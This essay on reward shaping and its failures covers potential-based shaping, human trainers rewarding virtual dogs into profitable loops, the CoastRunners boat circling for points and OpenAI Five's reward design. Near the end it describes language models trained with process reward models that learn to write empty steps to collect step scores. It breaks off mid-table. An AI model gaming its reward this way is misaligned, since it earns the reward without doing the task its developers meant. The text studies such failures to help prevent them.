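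When a task has several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no learner can do better by changing only its own. Potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria if the final potential is correct, but an incorrect one can add a new equilibrium. The guarantee also doesn't determine which equilibrium the learners reach. Grześ discusses a two-agent game with one equilibrium worth 10 points and another worth 9. Correct shaping preserves both, so the agents could still reach the one worth 9.

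### A first guess that experience corrects

Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as choosing different starting values. He compared two programs that use Q-learning, a close relative of Sarsa that updates each estimate using the best available next action. One program receives potential-based shaping rewards, while the other instead starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its Q-values for every state. Given the same experiences, the two programs change their Q-values by the same amounts.

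The first step of the five-step example shows why. The program with shaping starts with every Q-value at zero. It steps forward, receives 1.04 points, and calculates that its estimate was 1.04 too low. The program without shaping starts with estimates of −5 at the starting point and −4 one step closer. It receives no reward for the same step, but compares $0.99 \times (-4) = -3.96$ with −5 and also calculates that its estimate was 1.04 too low.

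The two programs also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values in a state, because adding the same number to all of those values doesn't change the differences. Most common methods choose this way, whether they always take the action with the highest Q-value or occasionally try a random one instead. Wiewiora notes that the result also holds for Sarsa, the bicycle's algorithm, and for versions that spread corrections back over earlier steps. For tasks with a manageable number of states, he recommends setting the initial Q-values directly instead of using shaping rewards. Setting them is harder when the states form a continuous range, as a bicycle's angles do, so shaping may still be useful there.

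This makes potential-based shaping different from the bicycle's first reward. A potential acts as an initial guess about which states are valuable, and experience gradually replaces that guess. The bicycle's progress reward remained part of what the agent was learning to maximise, so more experience could only make the agent better at collecting it. Skinner's dog trainer eliminated early rewards by raising the standard, whereas potential-based rewards never stop but gradually lose their influence on a successful learner.

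A bad guess can take a long time to correct, however. Wiewiora points out that if an agent's initial Q-values are too low, the time it needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values start high enough and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially, which is far slower. With high initial values, whatever the agent tries first turns out worse than predicted, so it moves on to something else, whereas with low ones it may stick with the first thing that turns out slightly better than predicted.

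A potential can also reward moves in the wrong direction. Köhler's dogs ran straight at food behind a fence when they started close to it, and a potential based on straight-line distance would encourage an agent to do the same. Suppose the agent is 2 steps from the food but has to back away to a distance of 5 before it can get round the fence. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it loses 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 points on its first three moves, while it gains 0.02 per step by standing at the fence. If the food gives 10 points, going round earns about 11.3 points, compared with 2 for standing still forever, but the agent has to make the whole trip at least once to find that out.

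If training stopped before then, the agent would still be at the fence and would look much like the circling bicycle. But the agent would be getting less reward than it could, so more exploration could fix its behavior without any change to the rewards. More exploration would not have fixed the bicycle's behavior if circling really did bring more reward.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) says that hand-made potentials can hinder training unless they are designed carefully, using knowledge of the task. It instead uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential and updates it as the agent learns. The paper proves that the method converges when the agent can store a separate value for every state. But an untrained agent's estimates contain no information about where the goal is, so this method can't replace a hint from someone who already knows about the fence.

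## People rewarding a virtual dog

Randløv and Alstrøm wrote the bicycle's rewards into the program in advance. Other researchers have a person watch the program learn and give a reward or punishment after each move, much as an animal trainer does. These live trainers mostly don't avoid the bicycle's problem, even though they can see a learner going round in circles and stop rewarding it.

### A path, a garden and a house

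In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people recruited online to train cartoon dogs to walk to a house without stepping into the garden. The yard was a three-by-three grid of tiles. From the bottom left corner, the correct route went up two tiles, then right two tiles to the house in the top right corner. The garden filled the four tiles off this route.

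After each move, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Each participant judged 24 moves, each by a different dog. These covered every possible move in the yard, so the researchers could add up what any route would earn.

One route loops up, up and right along the path, then down through the garden and left, back to the start. The dog received an average of +1.20 per lap, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a net positive reward for the loop. Most of them scolded the dog for the two moves into and through the garden, but they rewarded the three moves along the path and usually the move out of the garden as well. A dog that maximized its reward would keep walking this loop and never go into the house.

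A later analysis of the same data showed that 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, while another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path whichever way it was walking. Those 16 created an even easier loop, because their dogs could collect praise by pacing back and forth.

An invented example shows when such loops are worthwhile. Praise is worth 0.5, scolding is worth −0.5, and entering the house earns a treat worth 1 and ends the episode. The table gives the discounted return from the starting tile.

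| Discount factor | Straight to the house | Round the garden loop forever | Back and forth on the path, praised both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 17.0 | 50.0 |

A learner that cares little about the future goes home unless pacing is praised, while a patient one always prefers a loop.

A second experiment tested whether people would stop rewarding each step once a dog had learned the route. In it, 37 people trained a single dog for eight "days". The dog's improvement was programmed in advance, and on the last day it walked the garden loop. Participants had reduced their rewards by then, but the dog still received a net reward of +0.67 for the loop on average, and 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total.

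Four years later, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues gave 41 people a dog that walked the route perfectly for seven days in a row before it took the loop. The average profit had fallen to +0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So people do taper their rewards, as Skinner's dog trainer did, but slowly. They were still giving about 0.43 for each correct step along the path.

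In the last set of experiments, 540 people each trained one of six programs that actually learned from their rewards. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each. Four of the programs maximised reward, and the other two treated each reward as evidence of what the teacher wanted. One of these two started by treating all 2,592 possible ways of behaving in the yard as equally likely to be the intended one, then gave more weight to those that matched the rewarded moves.

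People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the two that tried to infer the teacher's intention reliably went into the house. The others kept collecting rewards on the path instead. A simulated teacher that rewarded arrival highly and punished detours taught all six to reach the house. Participants who saw their dog looping did not cut its rewards for correct steps any faster than other participants. In the first of these experiments, participants gave slightly more reward to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting those rewards. The results were much the same when the learner was a cartoon four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud onto the carpet.

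### Messages or mistakes?

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate. On this reading, the teacher gives a biscuit to tell the dog that its last move was right, and expects the dog to work out the whole route from such messages. The total reward for a lap doesn't matter because the teacher never intended the rewards to be added up.

A rival explanation is that the participants thought dogs were short-sighted. A dog that considers only the next reward would act the same way whether it treated feedback as an incentive or as a message, and the garden loop would be harmless. To test this, the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, which is the feedback for one lap in a different order, to no feedback. Of 39 participants, 35 said that it would. This weakens the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a dog might like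 the feedback from a lap without being able to plan one.

The slider mixed physical and spoken feedback, so some participants might have treated the physical feedback as incentive and the spoken feedback as comment. To check this, the researchers gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a scale with only scolding and praise. Profitable loops appeared in 36 cases in the first group and 35 in the second.

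The possibility that people simply fail to foresee loops is harder to rule out. Randløv and Alstrøm meant their rewards as incentives and still made this mistake, which Ho and colleagues note is common among people who understand reinforcement learning. A profitable loop on its own is therefore weak evidence that a teacher meant the rewards as messages. The experiments with live learners are better evidence, because participants saw the looping and carried on. But someone who sees a dog wander up and down a path may only conclude that it is slow, and participants lost nothing by giving it more virtual biscuits.

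The 16 people who rewarded any step on the path don't fit the theory well either. Praising a dog for walking away from the house wrongly signals that the move was correct. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first, or assumed that it could tell path from garden. When describing the task beforehand, 11 of the 16 had mentioned the house, so misunderstanding is not the main explanation.

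Work on punishment gives some support to the idea that people use feedback to communicate. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that conveys a message without imposing any loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss. Overall, there is strong evidence that people don't design their feedback as an incentive scheme, and weaker evidence that they are deliberately communicating. The first point matters more to someone building a learning program.

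### Positive circuits

Computer scientists had already seen these loops in programs trained by people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone named them positive circuits and traced them to trainers' habit of giving more reward than punishment. Of 46 people who had taught a program to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave mostly reward.

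With so much reward available, the dog is likely to find some sequence of moves that it can repeat for a net gain in reward. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the dog can then earn no more reward. Few trainers would think to give more reward for reaching the goal than the dog could get by repeating the sequence indefinitely.

Knox and Stone noticed that everyone who had trained programs with human rewards had used unusually strong discounting, apparently without commenting on it. They tested the effect of discounting on the hill-climbing car. They used the records of 19 trainers to build a model of what each would reward, then trained a program on each model. All 19 programs got the worst possible score with no discounting, and 18 did with a discount factor of 0.99. The programs collected more predicted reward as their driving got worse, so this is a well-documented case of rewarded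 behavior displacing the intended task.

Those trainers had originally taught a program that looked only at the next reward, so their feedback may have suited such a learner. In a second experiment, 42 people each trained a simulated robot to cross a 30-square maze. Each robot used one of five discount factors during training, which removed that problem. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose from 0 to 1. After training, the reward models of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one profitable loop, including those of half the trainers who had punished more than they rewarded.

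Setting the discount factor to zero removes the loops, because the program then chooses each move only for its immediate reward. It also simplifies the learning problem, since the program only has to predict the trainer's next reaction. But Knox and Stone (2014) explain in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that the trainer then has to micromanage. A reward for reaching the goal doesn't affect how the program values earlier moves, so the trainer must teach every one of them. If something later blocks the route, the program can't find another way to the goal, because it has only learned which moves earn immediate reward.

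Knox and Stone found a better remedy for simple tasks, letting the program keep receiving reward after it reached the goal. The robot went straight back to the start, and the program treated any reward it received next as a consequence of having finished. Performance was then generally good at every discount factor below 1. The invented dog shows why. Walking home brings a reward of 2.5 in four steps, or about 0.63 per step if the dog can immediately set off again. The garden loop brings about 0.17 per step and pacing brings 0.5, so going home repeatedly now yields the most reward. But the margin over pacing is small and would vanish if the trainer gave only ordinary praise at the door. They also found that generous trainers caused problems again when the program mostly updated its estimates for squares near its current position, as many practical learning methods do.

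Their maze results seem to conflict with those of Ho and colleagues on whether trainers adapt to the learner. Most trainers whose robots used a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 punished more than they rewarded. One trainer of a robot at 0.9 wrote that only the punishment key "worked". Knox and Stone took this partly as a sign of adaptation. But a looping robot makes more wrong moves, so a trainer who followed a fixed rule would also punish it more often. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the rewards people gave for the same correct moves, and they saw no useful adaptation. Both results could therefore be right.

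### Feedback as a comment on the learner's habits

Several researchers tried building programs that treat people's rewards as comments. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), for example, wrote algorithms that interpret feedback in light of the trainer's teaching strategy. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that the same move can deserve different comments, contrary to what these early methods assumed.

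Participants were told that a virtual dog was bad, alright or good at reaching a goal, and watched it behave that way twice. On the third run, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the forbidden tiles but wasn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They judged the step against what they had come to expect from the dog.

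Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves like this, the advantage of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the action's Q-value under the current policy $\pi$, as in the bicycle's algorithm, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the return from following that policy. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 2, 5 and 10. If the learner always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of +3. Once the learner always picks the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −5, and the best has an advantage of zero because it is no longer an improvement. A trainer who gave feedback this way would raise the standard as the learner improved, as Skinner's dog trainer did.

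MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH around this idea. The program's policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$. When the trainer gives feedback $f$ for an action, COACH changes them by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the fraction points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more common and negative feedback makes it rarer. The program never adds up future feedback, so a profitable lap has no attraction for it. In the yard, praise would strengthen the steps along the path and scolding would weaken the turn into the garden.

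COACH learned five behaviours on a small wheeled robot, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer used a trick from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave one large reward that strengthened the whole approach. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it. TAMER, Knox and Stone's earlier method, learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined separately trained parts. It could even unlearn a correct response if the trainer gave large rewards for that response and then a single small one, because the small reward lowered the program's estimate of the response's value.

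The robot results are more a demonstration than a test, because the trainer was a co-author who knew how the algorithm worked and the comparison with TAMER has no statistics. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the trainer's feedback matches the Q-value or the advantage, and even then the program may settle on a policy that small changes can't improve but a large one could. Ho and colleagues' later data fit the advantage poorly. If feedback matched the advantage, a dog that had walked the route perfectly for a week would get nothing for another correct step, but people still gave it 0.43. COACH can probably tolerate that, since extra praise for a correct step only reinforces it. Praise for walking the wrong way along the path would be a bigger problem, because COACH would learn to do that too.

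### What a click is worth to a real dog

People often train real dogs and children with praise and treats, yet few end up with a dog that walks back and forth on the garden path to earn more treats. Ho and colleagues suggest that either people are very bad at teaching with rewards, or dogs and children take rewards as messages, at least some of the time. They find the second explanation more likely, and mention experiments in which dogs, unlike wolves, responded to eye contact and other signs that a person meant to communicate. But they did not test any real learners, and they leave open whether children learn to exploit reward loops that their parents create.

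Dogs may instead avoid the garden loop because they get tired and full, or because they may care much more about the next biscuit than the tenth. The table's top row shows that a short-sighted learner avoids the loop without understanding anything about its teacher. Spock the dolphin did use a loophole, which produced a fish almost at once. An animal may therefore treat a reward as a message in one situation and as something to collect in another, and we can't tell which from good behaviour on a path.

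The same question arises about the trainer's click. In Skinner's account, a conditioned reinforcer such as the click strengthens whatever the animal did just before it, as food would. Timothy Shahan's 2010 review, *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, explored the alternative that such signals act as signposts, guiding an animal to food without strengthening the behavior they follow. The review drew partly on experiments that disrupted a trained response, for instance by feeding the animal beforehand. Responses that had earned more food were more persistent, but earning more conditioned reinforcers did not seem to increase persistence.

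Michael Davison and William Baum (2006) tested the two accounts with pigeons. The birds pecked at two keys, and some pecks produced only the light that normally came with food. If the light strengthened pecking, a bird should have gone back to the key that had just produced it. But when more lights on one key meant more food on the other, the birds tended to move to the other key.

Defenders of the older view can point out that animals will work to see a signal that food is coming but not for an equally informative signal that it isn't. This is hard to explain if animals want information for its own sake. It is easier to explain if the signals act as signposts, since only the first points towards food. Shahan extended the dispute well beyond clickers by asking whether food itself strengthens behaviour or merely guides it.

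For a trainer, the practical difference between a click that is rewarding in itself and one that only signals food is smaller than it sounds. Both accounts predict that clicks will lose their effect if they stop leading to food, so an animal shouldn't go on collecting them for long. If food follows every click, as Skinner advised, an animal that can earn clicks by repeating a loop has good reason to do so, even if it treats them only as signals. An ordinary reinforcement-learning program lacks the safeguard in the first case because it is trained only to maximize the reward number. Potential-based shaping makes that number work more like a signal, since the shaping rewards cancel out around a loop, but the people using the sliders did not calculate their rewards that way.

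## The racing boat, the flipped brick and the Dota 2 team

The people who trained virtual dogs chose their own rewards. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that was rewarded with the points already built into CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The program learned to steer the boat in circles, and it became a standard example from the early years of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. Two other examples from the same period are a robot arm that turned over a Lego brick and a team of programs that beat the world champions at Dota 2.

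### A boat race that rewarded hitting targets

Players of CoastRunners try to finish a race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI was testing learning programs on racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect how well a boat raced.

The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It drove round the lagoon in a large circle, timed to reach the targets just as they came back. On the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

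Here the subgoal clearly displaced the intended task because it earned more reward, as the game's own score shows. With Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, it was uncertain whether circling earned more than riding to the goal.

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This describes their effect fairly, although OpenAI mentions no separate reward for finishing. The points presumably work for human players because people who start a racing game already want to win.

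OpenAI did not report fixing the agent. It suggested letting the agent imitate human players, or inferring a reward from many similar games. It also thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. The virtual dogs give reason to doubt this, since people kept praising a dog's correct steps even when it was repeating them in a loop. But OpenAI's proposal included having people judge whole episodes, which would avoid that problem if they gave a low mark to any race the boat didn't finish.

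A simpler change would have been to award points for each target only once per race. The boat could not then have kept scoring by staying in the lagoon, but it might still have collected every target without crossing the finishing line.

### The arm that flipped the brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. An untrained arm almost never stacks two bricks by accident, so the researchers rewarded the intermediate stages.

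| Stage reached | Reward on each step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the brick | 0 to 0.125, more when closer |
| Fingers at the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick held above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, more when closer to the other brick |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The arm received the reward for its most advanced stage on every step it stayed at that stage. If it stacked the bricks after 50 steps, it earned 100 points over the rest of the attempt.

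Popov and colleagues ran into several failures before settling on these values. In one, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Later retellings say that this point was on the brick's underside, which would explain the result. Turning a brick upside down raises its underside by the brick's full height, so the program could count a brick still lying on the table as lifted.

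The boat had to keep hitting targets to keep scoring, whereas the arm could flip the brick once and leave it there. The arm was also being rewarded for a state that brought the brick no closer to being stacked. Potential-based shaping would have cancelled the boat's gains from circling, but a potential calculated from the wrong point on the brick would still have guided the arm towards flipping it.

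The paper doesn't give the reward values used when the arm flipped the brick. If they were like the final ones, flipping earned about 0.25 per step and stacking earned 1. Flipping would then have displaced stacking despite earning only a quarter as much, because flipping a brick is much easier to discover than stacking one.

In another failure, the arm held the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. A rough calculation with the final values shows why an unskilled arm might do this. Holding the brick right beside the stack earns nearly 0.5 per step. If a successful attempt to stack earns 1 per step from then on, and a failed attempt drops the brick and earns nothing more, trying to stack earns more than holding only if it succeeds at least half the time. An unskilled arm will succeed less often than that, so it earns more by holding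 the brick, but it can't improve at stacking without trying.

The published reward counts the brick as grasped only when it is at least 3 centimetres above the table, which is possible only if the arm is holding it. Popov and colleagues compared four versions of the reward, training ten agents on each:

- With a reward only for stacking, the agents didn't learn the task.
- With an added reward for grasping, they learned to grasp, but very slowly.
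- With rewards for reaching and grasping, they learned to grasp much sooner but got no further.
- With the full scheme, which also rewarded gradual progress towards each brick, they learned to stack.

In the third version, stacking already earned four times as much as grasping, but the agents never discovered how to stack. The full scheme fixed this by adding more subgoal rewards, including one for carrying the first brick towards the second. Removing or reducing the grasping reward would not have helped.

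Popov and colleagues also trained agents without subgoal rewards. They started each attempt somewhere along the path that an already trained controller took to a successful stack, so some attempts began close to the end of the task, much as the Brelands taught their chickens the last step first. With a reward only for stacking, the agents learned the task within a million steps, compared with up to 10 million for the staged reward from the ordinary starting positions. However, this method requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do the task. In a final test, a trained arm stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

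### Twenty subgoal rewards in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Heroes gain gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and creeps, which are small computer-controlled fighters that keep arriving during the game. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves roughly 20,000 decisions per hero, so a reward for winning gives little information about which decisions were good.

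Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, a team controlled by five copies of one neural network. They rewarded or penalised about twenty things besides winning. They chose most of the values at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game, and changed little afterwards. The main ones were:

| Event | Reward | Who received it |
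|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Whole team |
| Hero's health rising from zero to full | 2 | That hero |
| Hero dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | That hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | That hero |
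| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | That hero |

The last two values are negative because kills already bring in a lot of gold and experience. After the deduction, landing the killing blow on a creep is worth about 0.4 overall.

The raw rewards look easy to exploit, because destroying a barracks earned more than winning and creeps kept coming back, much as the boat's targets did. Berner and colleagues adjusted these rewards in three ways.

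OpenAI (2018) subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward to keep its Dota 2 agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both teams gain at once. The network played 80% of its training games against itself, so two copies could have learned to leave each other alone and collect gold from creeps for as long as possible. With the subtraction, if both teams earn 20 points from creeps, both end up with zero.

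They also reduced every reward except the one for winning or losing as the game went on:

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho \times 0.6^{\,T/10}$$

Here $\rho$ (rho) is the raw reward and $T$ is the number of minutes since the game began. After half an hour, a barracks was worth about 1.3 points, while winning was still worth 5. Berner and colleagues reduced the other rewards over time because heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect more reward late on, so training would otherwise have neglected the early stages. The reduction also made winning more important relative to the other rewards in a long game.

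Finally, they shared rewards among teammates. A setting called team spirit, written $\tau$ (tau), mixed each hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team average $\bar{\rho}$:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

At $\tau = 0$ each hero received only the reward it had earned, and at $\tau = 1$ all five received the same reward. Low values worked better very early in training, when a hero needed clear feedback on its own actions. Berner and colleagues raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 over the project, which removed any incentive to take gold that a teammate could have used better.

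### Match results and training on wins alone

OpenAI Five lost both its games at the main Dota 2 tournament in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. By then it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. OpenAI (2019) credits the improvement mainly to eight times more training computation.

It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, although that figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items. Even with those limits, the result is strong evidence that the subgoal rewards had not displaced winning.

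Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller version rewarded only for winning or losing. They measured skill on the TrueSkill scale, on which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8 points means winning roughly 80% of games. The win-only version reached 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program, but it needed far more games than a version with the full reward to reach the same skill. In an earlier experiment with one hero on each side, OpenAI reported that training on wins alone was about ten times slower and reached 70 points, compared with 90 for the best version with subgoal rewards.

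The five-hero comparison is imperfect because the win-only version also discounted future rewards much less. Still, both experiments suggest that subgoal rewards mainly saved time. Rewarding only success worked far better in Dota 2 than it did for the robot arm, probably because one team usually wins when two untrained teams play each other, whereas an untrained arm never stacks a brick.

### Why the Dota team kept trying to win

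Several features of the game and the reward probably helped. A team can destroy each building only once, and it has to destroy some of them anyway to reach the ancient. A hero loses reward when hurt and regains it when healed, so being hurt and then healed earns nothing overall. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but noted that its guarantees didn't apply. One reason is that a hero kept the reward for gold after spending or losing it.

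Gold and experience were therefore the most likely sources of a profitable loop, and the opponent mattered most there. Nobody could force the boat out of its lagoon, but a Dota team that only collects gold leaves the other side free to destroy its base. The losing team then misses the 5 points for winning and has the other side's 5 subtracted from its own reward. Discounting also limited the value of collecting gold indefinitely, since even at the longest setting used in training, an endless steady income was worth only as much as 14 minutes of that income without discounting.

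These explanations came after the fact. Berner and colleagues published tests of team spirit and several other settings, but none that removed the subtraction or the gradual reduction, so either might have been essential or unnecessary.

The agents showed some signs of displacement. At one stage, all five heroes stuck together on one of the map's three main paths, or lanes, and fought anyone who came. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because they lost the gold available in the other two lanes. The researchers began assigning heroes to lanes and deducting 0.15 points for every second spent in the wrong one. A later test suggested the lane assignments and deductions had made little difference, so more training alone might have ended the habit.

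The reward also did not reflect some improvements in play. While investigating a fault, a team member found that replacing 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros made the network win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The total reward hardly changed, which may be why training had never found the improvement. OpenAI also discovered that, because of a bug, the version that first beat amateur teams had been trained with a large penalty for heroes reaching level 25.

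### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the subgoal rewards more systematically. It trained a simulated robot on ten long tasks, starting from a model that had already learned from demonstrations. With PPO, the learning algorithm that OpenAI Five used, the robot succeeded in 78.2% of tests with a reward for success alone, 80.2% with an added reward for each completed subtask, and 81.8% with an added reward for continuous progress.

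They repeated the comparison with their own algorithm, which penalizes successful early steps less when the robot fails later in the task. The success rates rose to 87.8%, 89.4% and 89.0%. If each figure comes from 500 tests, as their standard procedure implies, the last two differ by two tests, and even the larger gaps under PPO could be due to chance. Changing the algorithm clearly mattered more than changing the reward. Subgoal rewards didn't make the robot worse in any of these tests, perhaps because a model trained on demonstrations starts out close to the right behaviour.

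Zhang and colleagues suspect that progress rewards distract the robot once it is good at the task, so they phase the rewards out. Tests of programs that operate phone apps offer some support for this. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) reports a success rate of 39.7% with no reward for intermediate milestones and 44.0% with a moderate one, but a decline when the reward was large.

Many robot trainers now use a neural network to judge progress from camera images, which can create a new version of the flipped-brick problem. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robo-Dopamine* that such a network may give high scores to unfamiliar scenes where the robot has made no progress. Their system estimates progress once from the starting image and once from an image of the goal, and largely ignores the result when the two estimates disagree. It then gives a potential-based reward.

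Another precaution is to cap the total reward from subgoals. *DenseReward* (2026) keeps the sum of its progress rewards similar in scale to the reward for success. But Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found that a learner can fail even with a strict cap.

Metoyer's agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Each agent had three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. A need was a number that started at 0.5 and grew over time until the agent satisfied it. The subgoal reward was the fall in the sum of the squared needs, so an agent could gain at most $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ from it in an episode. Solving the task earned up to 1 additional point. In all 200 grid layouts that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal was worth more than 0.75 in total.

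When the needs grew quickly, some agents still learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly, which satisfied one need while the other two rose to their maximum. Nine of these agents had an average return of −0.94, and none did better than the best route to the goal on any layout. The subgoal therefore displaced the task without earning more reward than the task would have, in an ordinary reinforcement-learning program with no instinct to explain it.

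Metoyer also gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. The best policy would use it once or twice and then go on to the goal. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. Their choices stayed close to random, so they had failed to learn the task rather than become fixed on the reset. A penalty of 0.1 points for each reset made every run succeed.

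The same subgoal reward seemed to help when no reset was available. With slowly growing needs, all 20 runs learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 runs rewarded only for reaching the goal. When Metoyer added the free reset, only one of 20 runs succeeded.

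## Language models rewarded for each reasoning step

A language model working on a mathematics problem can always write another line and collect whatever score the process reward model (PRM) gives it, an option much like the free reset in Metoyer's grid world. In October 2024, Gao and colleagues published the first detailed account of a model exploiting this. Several groups have since found ways to limit the exploitation, but researchers still disagree about whether process rewards are worth using in training.

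### How a PRM learns to score steps

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, then train it on solutions in which each step has a label. Let $y_k$ be 1 if step $k$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r_k$ be the PRM's score, between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss

$$-\big[y_k \log r_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-r_k)\big]$$

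When a process reward model (PRM) scores a correct step at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, compared with 2.3 for a score of 0.1. The PRM therefore learns to give high scores to steps that resemble the ones labelled correct.

People can write the labels, as they did for PRM800K, a widely used set of mathematics solutions. This is expensive, so Gao and colleagues generated labels automatically. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong solutions. They then cut each solution off after every step and had the same model finish it eight times. If any of the eight attempts reached the right answer, they labeled the last step before the cut correct.

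This is a lenient test. Suppose the model recovers from a mistaken step in one attempt out of five. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is $1-0.8^8$, or 83%, so the step will usually count as correct. A step that adds nothing is even more likely to count as correct, because it leaves the problem about as hard as before. Human annotators should catch more of the mistakes, but those who check only whether a line is true have no reason to mark down a useless one.

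### Why a PRM that picks good answers can train a model badly

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K. They tested it by having it choose among 1,024 solutions that another model had written for each problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The PRM's top choice was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. But when they used the same PRM to supply rewards in the usual way, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model being trained averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

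Part of the explanation is that the two uses combine step scores differently. When developers use the scores to pick an answer, they commonly rate each solution by its lowest step score, so extra steps can't raise the rating. Reinforcement learning normally adds the scores, so extra steps can raise the total.

The PRM also scores different text in the two uses, because only training changes the model that writes the solutions. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a model in training produces text further and further from the PRM's training data, where the scores are extrapolations. Even a slight rewording can change the scores substantially. A full 500-update run by Cheng and colleagues involved about 256,000 solutions, and each update pushed the model towards whatever had just scored well. If the PRM overrates some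 rare kind of text, a run of that length gives the model many chances to produce it and then learn to produce it more often.

A PRM's accuracy at spotting errors therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a reward, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* also warns.

### Empty steps worth 146 points

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on questions from a collection called MathInstruct and tested it on MATH. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score. One question asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. After training, the model's solution began and ended like this:

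| Step | PRM score |
|---|---|
| Understand pattern | 0.98 |
| Find known numbers | 0.97 |
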